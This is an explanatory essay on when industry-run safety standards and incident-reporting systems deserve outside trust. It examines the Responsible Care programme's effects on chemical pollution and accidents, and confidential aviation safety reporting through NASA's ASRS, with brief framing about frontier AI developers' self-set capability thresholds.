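# When industry-run safety standards and incident databases earn outside trust, and whether frontier AI developers meet the conditions

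## What industry-run safety schemes are and why outsiders doubt them

In industry self-regulation, companies in the same business agree on rules for their own conduct and do some or all of the enforcing themselves. In hazardous industries such as aviation, chemicals, oil and nuclear power, this often involves a member-set standard, a safety rule that companies write for themselves, usually through a trade association. It may also involve an incident database, a shared collection of reports on accidents, failures and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). One example is the collection of confidential reports that pilots file about their own mistakes. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to regulate themselves too. They set their own capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which they promise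 stronger safeguards or a halt.

Regulators, insurers, customers and the public have to decide whether to rely on an industry-run safety scheme. Outside trust is their willingness to rely on it when that decision has consequences, and it is warranted only if the scheme works as its members claim.

### From private club to public law

Governments back some industry-run safety schemes and have no role in others. In *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, places these schemes on a continuum that ends in ordinary regulation. At the private end, companies write the rules and monitor one another without government oversight. The US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began roughly this way.

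In some schemes, a regulator holds off on making rules as long as the industry behaves. In 2010 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed rules against unexpectedly large phone bills. It shelved them when the wireless trade association revised its own code, but kept the right to act if companies broke that code. In other schemes, an official body vets the industry's rules, as Britain's Office of Fair Trading did for many years with consumer codes. A self-regulatory organization makes and enforces rules for its members. In the strongest form, a government agency oversees the organization and can reject its rules. Under delegation, a regulator lets a company carry out some of the regulator's checks on that company.

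At the public end, the industry's own standard becomes law. The American toy industry wrote its first safety standard in 1976, and in 2012 the federal product safety agency made a later version mandatory. The closer a scheme is to this end, the more people depend on it without having chosen to.

### Being trusted and deserving it

Regulators show that they trust a standard by writing it into law. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tracks these cases in its *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database*, which lists 8,463 different standards in 20,071 records. Industry did not write all of them. According to NIST's *Use of Standards by U.S. Federal Agencies*, the database also includes international standards and some that government wrote for itself. But NIST (2023) explains that under a 1995 statute, agencies keep their use of their own standards to a minimum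 and prefer "voluntary consensus" standards, which are written by committees that usually include companies.

An insurer that trusts a safety scheme uses its findings to set premiums. American nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and its inspectors score each plant. The score is considered in setting the plant's insurance costs, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. But the insurer is the industry's own collective, so this is weaker evidence of outside trust than an independent insurer's use of the scores would be. INPO also keeps its reports confidential, according to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, so other insurers would struggle to do the same.

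Purchasers show trust by requiring a certificate before they buy, and opinion polls measure the public's trust. According to the National Academies, when US chemical companies started Responsible Care in 1989, polls showed that much of the public thought the industry had no self-control and took no responsibility for its operations.

In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that public debate has focused on who is trusted when it should focus on who is trustworthy. Pollsters can easily find out who is trusted. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. But these answers express attitudes towards a type of person and may not reflect the evidence. Finding out who is trustworthy is much harder, because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness.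 O'Neill argues that outsiders need evidence about honesty, competence, reliability and motive in the particular case, in a form that non-experts can use.

In offshore oil, the regulator trusted industry standards more than they deserved. For decades the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, wrote technical standards for drilling, and the US Department of the Interior adopted many of them as regulations. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 men. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, concluded that API could not be a reliable standard-setter while it was also the industry's chief lobbyist. One industry representative told the commissioners that API's safety proposals had come to express the "lowest common denominator", a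 level that almost any operator could already reach. Federal rules contained no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement, and a failure in that work was part of the disaster.

The commissioners relied on what industry insiders told them. *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011) reported API's complaint that they had cast doubt on an entire industry after reviewing a single incident. But the commission had evidence beyond that incident. From 2004 to 2009, workers in US waters died at more than four times the rate, per hour worked, of workers in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. That comparison can't separate the effect of API's standards from other differences between the two regions, but it does make it hard to blame the deaths on the inherent dangers of drilling.

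### Why rivals band together

API's complaint about guilt by association describes the main reason these schemes exist. Outsiders usually can't see inside an individual plant, so they judge each company partly by what they know of its industry. When one company has an accident, people revise their opinion of all the others. Customers, investors and regulators may then punish companies that did nothing wrong. A careful company can't fully protect itself from this, because its reputation depends on its least careful rival, so it has a reason to want common rules. Companies also want to head off government regulation, which might cost more and be less flexible.

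Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* examines 92 accidents in the US chemical industry between 1980 and 2000. It measures how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved over the five days after each accident, compared with what the wider market would have predicted. In the years before the Bhopal disaster, an average accident took about 0.3% off the shares of other companies in the same branch of the industry. Bhopal happened in December 1984, when gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in India and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. In the five years after it, the average loss was about 1.1%. Insurers were similarly undiscriminating. One broker complained at the time that Bhopal had given underwriters an excuse to refuse anything connected with chemicals. The nuclear industry had recognised this shared risk five years before Bhopal, when INPO's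 founding chairman described each plant operator as "a hostage of each other licensee".

After the chemical companies launched Responsible Care, an accident at one company barely lowered the share prices of others. Earlier studies had found that members cut their pollution no faster than non-members, so Barnett and King think outreach (plant tours, contact with local officials, and reassurance after an accident) is a likelier explanation than safer plants. They did not measure that outreach directly, so this remains an inference, but either way, reduced suspicion is poor evidence that the plants became safer.

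### Free riding, cover and paper adoption

Barnett and King also found that the programme protected members from other companies' accidents no better than it protected non-members. This invites free riding, where a company benefits from the industry's shared reputation without paying for the safety work behind it.

A small example with invented numbers makes the temptation plain. Ten companies share one reputation. Each can spend $4 million a year on real safety work, and each company that does so saves the industry $10 million in expected losses. The saving spreads evenly, so every company gains $1 million from it, including the one that paid. Nobody outside can tell who did the work. One company's yearly gain then looks like this:

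| | The other nine do the work | The other nine skip it |
|---|---|---|
| This company does the work | $10m − $4m = $6m | $1m − $4m = −$3m |
| This company skips it | $9m | $0 |

The company is $3 million better off if it skips, whatever the others do. If all ten skip for that reason, each ends up with nothing instead of $6 million.

Now suppose that inspectors check, and that a company caught skipping the work pays a penalty. Doing the work becomes the better choice once the penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds $3 million. No penalty is large enough if nobody checks, and a $5 million penalty is enough only if inspectors catch more than six in ten of the companies that skip the work.

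The result also depends on the losses being split evenly. A company that bore half of the industry's losses would save itself $5 million by spending $4 million, so it would do the work even if no one checked. This is consistent with the account of Responsible Care in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003), which reports that the companies that sustained the programme tended to be large and heavily committed to chemicals. Such firms can keep a scheme alive for a while, but free riding may still drive members out until it collapses. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) starts from that danger.

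Free riders are at least visibly outside the scheme, but a company with a poor record may join it for protection. In court, a member can point to its adherence to accepted industry practice as a sign that it was not wilfully negligent. That protection is worth most to the companies with the most to fear, so a scheme that does not screen its applicants can end up attracting the firms that outsiders would most like to avoid. Economists call this problem adverse selection.

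A company can also adopt a code only on paper. It signs the code, pays its dues and puts the logo on its website, but changes nothing in the plant. In the example above, that company is in the bottom row of the table, even though it is a member. British payday lenders, who make small, short-term loans, adopted industry standards in 2012. When the government surveyed their customers the next year, it found that lenders were not fully keeping to the standards, and concluded that the industry had failed to regulate itself effectively.

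Barnett and King explain that outsiders can learn something about a company from its membership only if three conditions hold. Joining must be worthwhile for good performers but not for bad ones. Someone credible, usually a third-party auditor, must certify that members follow the rules. And outsiders must be able to reward or punish companies individually. Trade associations are poorly placed to meet these conditions, because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other, and an association that depends on its members' support is reluctant to expel any of them.

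### Why outsiders use the schemes anyway

The main reason to use industry schemes despite these doubts is that companies know more than outsiders. The oil spill commission criticized API but acknowledged its long-standing technical expertise. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* summarizes the commission as finding that no government body could match private industry's operational knowledge. Companies also hold the incident data, since a near miss that stays inside a plant is known only from the plant's own records and its staff's memories.

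Another attraction is that an association can often revise a code faster than an agency can rewrite a regulation, which matters where technology changes quickly. Industry schemes can also cover areas that governments can't. The OECD points out that free-speech protections leave some governments with little power over advertising, and Andrew King argues in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that multinational companies can set rules across borders that no single nation controls.

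These are good reasons to draw on an industry's knowledge but not to take its word, because the gap in knowledge that makes the scheme useful also makes it hard for outsiders to check. The oil spill commissioners thought the offshore industry would not reduce its risks adequately without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone would not reduce them as far as possible.

### Questions to put to a scheme

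An outsider deciding whether to rely on a scheme can work through seven questions.

1. Do members perform better than similar companies that stayed out? Answering this takes outcome data, meaning measurements of the harm itself, such as crashes or toxic releases, and not just records of procedures followed. It also means ruling out a selection effect, a difference between members and non-members that was there before the scheme began.

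2. Will people report what goes wrong? Weeks before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the rig's owner, Transocean, had its crews surveyed. Of those who took part, 46% felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

3. What counts as an incident, and who sees the record? BP said in 2009 that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. In that same decade an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and federal investigators found that managers had measured and rewarded personal safety while neglecting the hazards of the process itself.

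4. Who writes the standard, and who adopts it? An agency that can reject or tighten a draft is in a different position from one that copies it into law.

5. Do unfavourable results come out? A company that chooses which findings to publish can look safe without being so.

6. Who checks compliance? It may be the company itself, its trade association, or a body independent of both, in which case the check is third-party certification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King observes that the more successful programmes often use third parties.

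7. What happens to violators? In its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants, or delay starting them, until they had fixed particular safety problems. Responsible Care, Lenox notes, went through its first decade with no history of expelling members who failed to comply.

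## Testing whether members perform better: Responsible Care in chemicals

The US chemical industry adopted Responsible Care when the industry's reputation was falling sharply. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. The Bhopal disaster caused much of this decline. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. In October 1989, members of the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), ratified Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

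### What members signed up to

Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning, pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport and the safe use of products by customers. None required a company to achieve a specific result. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

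Each company also assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* reports that there was no deadline at first, and that only a consultant who added up the totals knew how any one company was doing. In 1996 the association's board set a deadline of the end of 1999. It also began giving the names of laggards to one of its committees, and board members and staff urged those companies to do more. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association expelled none.

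Outsiders who asked for details rarely got them. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 members' facilities in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required members to make public. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question, or about one facility in ten overall. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information.

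Even a scheme this gentle could have reduced pollution. Chief executives whose companies lagged might feel embarrassed in front of their peers, managers might come to care more about pollution, and companies could share techniques at the association's many workshops. But companies might also join to deflect criticism and then put less effort into cutting pollution. These possibilities lead to opposite predictions about members' pollution, and King and Lenox tested which was right.

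### What the pollution records showed

They could do so because of the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of toxic chemicals that American plants release. Since 1987 the law has required manufacturing plants to report these releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year, whether or not their owners belong to Responsible Care. The rule applies to plants with at least ten full-time employees that make or process more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical, or use more than 10,000 pounds of one. The plants measure or estimate their own releases, so the inventory is not an independent measurement, but the trade association does not control its contents.

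King and Lenox used the records of 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. About 1,500 companies owned them, 130 of which belonged to the programme in 1990. Because some of the listed chemicals are far more dangerous than others, King and Lenox weighted them using the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency reporting, and gave more weight to those with a lower threshold. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a facility would normally emit each year, given its size and branch of the industry, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that estimate. They counted a company as improving if its average score fell from one year to the next.

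From the start, members were larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals than non-members, and they polluted more than other companies in the same branch of the industry.

King and Lenox analysed improvement from 1990 onwards in two ways. One model compared members with non-members of similar size, visibility and starting emissions. Members improved more slowly, and the difference was statistically significant but small relative to the normal variation in a company's emissions. The other, a fixed-effects model, compared each company with itself over time to remove the influence of its permanent characteristics. It showed no statistically significant effect of membership.

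The fixed-effects result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it depends on the few companies that joined or left the programme. Companies that were members throughout the period don't contribute to the estimate, since they have no time outside the programme for comparison. The model does suggest that companies did not change much after joining. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that membership slowed improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

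### How selection can flatter a scheme

Figures from a later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, could easily have led someone to the opposite conclusion. The study followed 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 companies between 1988 and 2001. Its main measure, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee, fell by 11.8% a year among members and 2.6% a year among non-members between 1990 and 2000. At those rates, it would fall over ten years by about 72% for a member and 23% for a non-member.

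Members' faster improvement is evidence that Responsible Care worked only if they would have improved as slowly as non-members had they stayed out, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Over the whole period, members' plants emitted about three times as much per employee as non-members' plants, and their owners had 17 plants on average, against four for non-members. King and Lenox had found that heavy polluters tend to improve faster than clean companies in any case, perhaps because they still have cheap fixes available. Federal air rules were also forcing plants with large emissions of hazardous air pollutants to install better controls, whether or not they belonged to the programme.

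The table shows how much the conclusion depends on what members would have done otherwise. The figures in the left-hand column are assumptions.

| Members' yearly fall if they had stayed out | Their actual yearly fall | What the programme contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (the same as non-members) | 11.8% | 9.2 points of improvement |
| 11.8% | 11.8% | Nothing |
| 14% | 11.8% | 2.2 points of harm |

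In the middle row, the entire gap between members and non-members comes from which companies joined. Nobody can observe the values in the left-hand column directly, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had to estimate them.

They did this with instrumental variables. An instrument is something that makes a company more likely to join but does not otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. Their example is Dow Chemical. If Dow faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes more attractive to the whole company. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. By focusing on differences in membership that arise this way, the researchers can get closer to the result of an experiment that assigned plants to the programme at random.

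A company with only one plant has no plants elsewhere to examine, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other instruments for the full sample, such as whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Those companies had joined for the lobbying and other services, and had to take part in the programme when the association made it compulsory.

The method relies on assumptions that nobody can fully prove. If Dow's engineers in New Jersey passed a cleaner process on to their colleagues in Louisiana, pressure in New Jersey would affect pollution in Louisiana independently of Responsible Care. The researchers ran statistical checks for such problems and found no sign of them, but these checks catch only some failures.

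After the correction, the apparent benefit disappeared. The best estimate for the full sample was that membership raised a plant's pollution per employee by 5%, with a plausible range from 2% lower to 12% higher. That range is consistent with no effect, but it makes a worthwhile reduction unlikely. When the researchers let the effect vary over time, members' pollution per employee was 7% to 9% higher in some periods, which is more than the average plant's yearly improvement of 6%. But these estimates passed only a lenient significance test, which a programme with no effect would pass about one time in ten. In the final version of the study, which covered more plants, the estimated increase was about 15%. The size of the harm is uncertain, but no version of the study found a general benefit.

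Selection can also make members look worse than they are. Before using instrumental variables to correct for selection, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared plants with the same size, branch and previous year's pollution, and found that members polluted about 20% more. The correction removed most of that gap. Their explanation is that companies that found pollution hard to cut were the most eager to join. An outsider who knows only that members differ from non-members can't tell which way the comparison is biased.

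The study could have missed a benefit. If Responsible Care led to cleaner technology that non-members copied, both groups would have improved and the comparison would not show it. Employee numbers are also a rough proxy for output, since a plant that automates will seem to pollute more per worker, although the researchers still found no benefit when they used total pollution. They also examined only one of the six codes, and a programme created in response to Bhopal might have focused on preventing accidents.

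### Accidents may be different

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, examined that possibility in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They used federal records of workplace accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Employers must report these accidents, so the data again cover both members and non-members. The sample had 2,963 plants and 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001.

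Before any adjustment, members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 a year for every 100 plants against 1.12. But members' plants were probably more dangerous to begin with, so the researchers again needed an instrument. They used the share of a company's toxic releases made up of hazardous air pollutants. Companies with a high share had to install new controls under federal law anyway, so the programme's pollution code cost them little extra and they were more likely to join. The controls mostly burn or absorb fumes before they leave the plant, which doesn't prevent accidents such as falls or burst vessels.

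After this correction, the researchers estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 members' plants, a 69% reduction. They estimated an 86% reduction in accidents that involved the chemical process itself or a breach of rules related to the codes. They found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

This is the best evidence in Responsible Care's favour and deserves some weight, but the size of the effect is doubtful. The 69% figure implies that without the programme members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, almost four times non-members' actual rate. For the narrower group of process and code-related accidents, the implied rate is even higher, at 6.70. The two figures can't both be right, because the wider group includes every accident in the narrower one. The estimates rest on only about 126 accidents at members' plants, and they passed only the lenient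 test of significance. When the researchers matched members with similar-looking non-members instead of using the instrument, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

The benefit may also have faded. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme may have helped mainly early adopters, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

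A scheme without penalties could plausibly still cut accidents without cutting pollution. An explosion hurts the company that has it, through damage, legal claims and higher insurance costs, so a company that prevents one keeps much of the benefit. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that senior managers can do a lot simply by paying attention, and a chief executive who has to sign a safety report every year, and answer to other chief executives, is more likely to do so. Workers also have an obvious interest in helping. Cutting toxic releases often means buying new equipment, and since several of the chemicals in the inventory were unregulated, a company that cut them might gain nothing. Companies therefore have a much stronger incentive to free ride on pollution, so a good record on accidents would be no reason to trust the same scheme to reduce toxic releases.

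### Adding outside auditors

King and Lenox thought the programme's main weakness was that informed outsiders did not impose penalties. They contrasted it with the nuclear industry's INPO, which was backed by a government regulator. Responsible Care did have a form of checking. From 1994, members could volunteer for a visit from a team of industry managers and selected outsiders, assembled by a consultant the association had hired. Nash explains that such a team would confirm that a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but would not evaluate whether the plan worked.

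In June 2002 the association approved compulsory third-party certification. Members had to obtain certificates from 2005, and the first round was due to finish by the end of 2007. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that Terry Yosie, the association's vice president for Responsible Care, responded to the criticism of members' pollution by pointing to reforms already under way, including a new management system in place of the old codes.

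If certification worked, members' results should have improved more after 2005 than non-members' did. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made this comparison for emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made it for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no discernible effect. An early draft of the emissions study had a more encouraging finding, which Li and colleagues cited in 2014 as a sign that certification could help where a programme was failing, but that finding does not appear in the published version.

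These results can't rule out a small benefit, but they are a reason not to assume that independent auditing solves the problem. The reform made the auditors more independent but didn't change what they checked. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Management System Certification*, auditors visit headquarters and individual facilities to check that a company has a management system "to drive continual performance improvement". A plant can have excellent procedures for setting targets and reviewing progress without reducing its emissions.

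Today's rules keep this approach. More than 250 companies practise Responsible Care in the United States, and each must renew its certificate every three years. A company can choose between the programme's own management standard and a version combined with ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. It must also follow codes on product safety, process safety and security. ANAB, an accreditation body, must approve the auditors, but they do not visit every site. Kuraray, a chemical maker and member of the programme, reports in *Responsible Care® and the American Chemistry Council* that 30% of its US sites, including its US headquarters, must be certified in each three-year cycle.

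### The figures that members publish now

Members are much more open than they were in 1992. The American Chemistry Council's website gives three years of results for each company, including chemical releases from process failures, transport incidents, injuries, some air emissions and water use, so outsiders can now compare members. But the companies supply most of the data, and the council's *Individual Member Company Performance Reporting* carries a warning that the association "cannot, and does not, independently verify" its accuracy.

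Responsible Care members report good safety results. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports that since 2017 members have had 24% fewer of the most serious class of process safety events and their employees' injury rate has fallen by 26%. The association's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) adds that members are five times safer than US manufacturing as a whole and three times safer than the chemical industry overall.

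These may all be accurate, but they don't show that Responsible Care made anyone safer. No trend is given for non-members, so a reader can't tell whether members did better than the rest of the industry. The comparison with the wider chemical business, like the 11.8% and 2.6% figures, doesn't adjust for the kinds of company in each group. Members were far larger than non-members in the 1990s, and if they still are, they may have had lower injury rates before they joined.

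The figure for hazardous air pollutants is easier to check because it comes from the Toxics Release Inventory, but the trend can depend on which facilities are counted. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported a 2% increase since 2017, alongside a 14% increase in the number of facilities reporting. The Council's *Protecting the Environment* now reports a 6% decrease between 2017 and 2023 and notes that changes in the scope of the data may make 2020 hard to compare with earlier years. A fair comparison would follow the same facilities throughout.

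### The test an outsider can apply

Researchers could test Responsible Care only because the law required plants to report their toxic releases publicly. The association's own records could not have shown whether members performed better, because they began with the programme, covered only members and measured how many practices a company had adopted. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. The EPA still maintains the inventory of these reports and published the national figures for 2023 in August 2025 (*New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives*, 2025).

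To run the same test on another scheme, an outsider needs a list of members with their joining dates, and outcome data that both members and non-members must report, preferably to a government body, starting some years before the scheme did. The outsider can then compare how much each group's rate of improvement changed once the scheme began. This accounts for any fixed difference between the groups, but not for new pressures that affect only one of them.

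King and Lenox made this comparison for total emissions, using the years before 1990 as the baseline. After 1990, non-members' yearly improvement rose by about 11 percentage points. Members' rose by less than 2, so they were cutting pollution hardly any faster than before the programme began. When a scheme fails, its members' emissions may still fall, as they did here, when the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions dropped by nearly half. But the decline doesn't speed up when the scheme starts, or it speeds up for non-members instead.

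King and Lenox offer a more favourable interpretation, in which Responsible Care turned the attention of campaigners and regulators towards non-members and frightened those companies into improving. If so, the programme did the public some good, but an insurer or regulator would still be wrong to go easier on a company because it was a member.

Companies that join late or leave early provide a second check, because if the scheme works, their results should change when they join or leave. If a scheme publishes figures only for its members, outsiders can make neither comparison and should regard its benefits as unproven, however good the figures look.

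The test works best for frequent harms such as pollution. Serious accidents were so rare that, even with 14 years of records on almost 3,000 plants, the estimated benefit ranged from less than one accident avoided a year for every 100 plants to about three. For a smaller industry, or for disasters on the scale of Bhopal, there may never be enough events for the test to work. Outsiders then have to learn from near misses, which they hear about only if the people involved are willing to report them.

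## Getting people to report mistakes: confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, outside Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, and their chart showed the altitude limits poorly, so they descended to 1,800 feet too soon. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain.

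The United pilots had reported their near miss. Their airline had recently started an internal programme for anonymous safety reports, and NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) recounts that United warned its other pilots about the approach and notified the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. But there was no established way to warn other airlines' crews. According to *Secret is safe*, published by AOPA, an association of private pilots, the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information. The near miss became more widely known only when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, looked into the crash.

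### Why pilots would not confess to the regulator

The FAA opened a national reporting programme in May 1975. In the circular announcing it, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency conceded that many incidents might go unreported because people feared punishment. It therefore offered to waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if any one of them reported it within five days, except in cases of accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Reports went to FAA headquarters on a form that asked for a name and signature. People who wanted anonymity had to request it, and the FAA would grant it as far as the law allowed.

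Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that the FAA's reporting programme ran for about a year "without result". The FAA would read the reports and could also suspend the licences of the people who filed them. Most aviation organisations opposed the programme. Their members had contributed to an FAA study of near collisions in the 1960s and early 1970s, and they believed the agency had withheld the data from them and manipulated or omitted parts of it.

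So the FAA turned to NASA, which does aeronautical research and has no power to punish pilots. NASA would act as an "honest broker", collecting and analysing the reports while the FAA paid for the programme. After the FAA made some changes, such as keeping airlines' names out of the database, the main pilot and controller organisations agreed to recommend the programme to their members. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

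The offer of leniency had hardly changed. The deadline was still about five days and the exclusions were the same, but a different agency now opened the envelopes and removed the names. This is good evidence that who receives the reports matters, although the pilots' organisations changed their advice at the same time, and their support probably brought in some of the reports.

### The path of one report

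Suppose an airline's first officer misreads a chart and starts descending too early, and a controller notices in time. She fills in a form on the ASRS website or posts a paper one. The top part, the identification strip, carries her name and contact details. Two analysts read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. ASRS analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If the controller has also reported the event, the analysts combine the two accounts into one record.

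They choose some reports for full analysis. If they choose hers, an analyst may call to ask what confused her about the chart. ASRS is confidential rather than anonymous because the analysts need her name until they have finished asking questions. Then they remove it, along with anything else that could identify her, and return the strip to her as proof that she reported. They may even replace the airport's name with "ZZZ". The analysts code the record, check it and add it to a public database, and ASRS destroys the original. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify the reports, so each record gives only the reporter's account.

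If the chart is misleading, ASRS alerts whoever can correct it, but it cannot order a change. In 2023, an alert about a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, led an FAA office to find that two of its charts disagreed and to promise a correction. After another alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. ASRS issued 36 alerts in February 2026 and has issued more than 8,150 since it began, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

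### What the protection covers

The first officer has two kinds of protection. One is a federal regulation that bars the FAA from using her ASRS report in enforcement, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. ASRS forwards accident reports to the NTSB and crime reports to the Justice Department, with the names still attached.

The other concerns the penalty. The FAA may learn of her mistake in some other way, perhaps from the controller, and can then still find that she broke a rule. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions, which the FAA last reissued in 2021 in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

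1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that she lacked the qualifications or competence to fly.
3. The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in any enforcement action during the previous five years.
4. She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have.

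In 1979 Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, objected that this lets wrongdoers escape. He attacked what he called the "blanket immunity" in the original scheme, under which one person's report protected everyone involved, and the FAA held that it could not enforce its rules properly. Pilots' groups protested loudly, and the two sides compromised. Today's waiver protects only people who file reports themselves. It also can't protect someone who keeps getting caught, because a finding of violation counts against a pilot for five years.

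William Reynard, who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, thought the compromise had probably saved the programme, because pressure for effective enforcement would eventually have ended a broader waiver. His *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* suggests that a reporting system could conceivably succeed without waiving penalties, but that a ban on using the reports as evidence is essential. Later experience at least partly supports the first point, since people kept reporting in growing numbers after the FAA narrowed the waiver.

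The system is still somewhat unfair, because a careless pilot who files a report within ten days avoids a suspension that an equally careless pilot who doesn't file has to serve. The FAA accepts this to learn about mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden.

### Reporting inside the airlines

Because ASRS removes the names, an airline can't use its records to find out which of its crews need help. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) deals with this at company level. An employee reports to a committee with members from the airline, the employees' union and the FAA, who decide together whether to accept the report and what to do about it, such as giving the crew more training. If they accept it, the employee gets limited protection from punishment. Pilots rejected the regulator's involvement in 1975, but their union is now involved too. More than 500 organisations have signed ASAP agreements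 with the FAA, according to Air Facts Journal.

Airlines also monitor flight data. Onboard recorders log measurements such as speed and altitude, and software flags flights that went outside normal limits, for example by coming in to land too fast. This catches events that the crew never noticed or chose not to report. The data can't show why a crew came in too fast, so airlines still need pilots' accounts.

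Airlines and the FAA pool both kinds of information in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). According to the reference page *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)*, its participants included 40 US airlines and 130 corporate and business operators in November 2020, and participants meet confidentially twice a year to compare problems. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which government and industry formed in 1997, uses such data to choose safety measures, which airlines adopt voluntarily.

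### Why more reports may not mean more danger

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and averaged 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA wrote in April 2026 that ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received more than 2.3 million since it began. February 2026 was quieter, with 8,846 reports. Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of those, and controllers sent 266.

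Flying has not become 25 times more dangerous since 1976. The number of reports depends on how many mistakes people make and on what share of those mistakes they report. It can also rise because there are more flights, or because airlines now send ASAP reports to ASRS electronically. An airline with 100,000 flights a year, and invented figures, shows the problem:

| | Mistakes | Share reported | Reports | Mistakes per 1,000 flights |
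|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Crews become twice as willing to report | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 10 |
| They are twice as willing, and mistakes halve | 500 | 20% | 100 | 5 |
| They are half as willing, and mistakes double | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 20 |

In the second row, reports double although the airline is as safe as before. Three rows have 100 reports each, but the airline in the last row makes mistakes four times as often as the one in the third. Only the right-hand column is a rate, and nobody can work it out from the reports without knowing what share of mistakes people reported.

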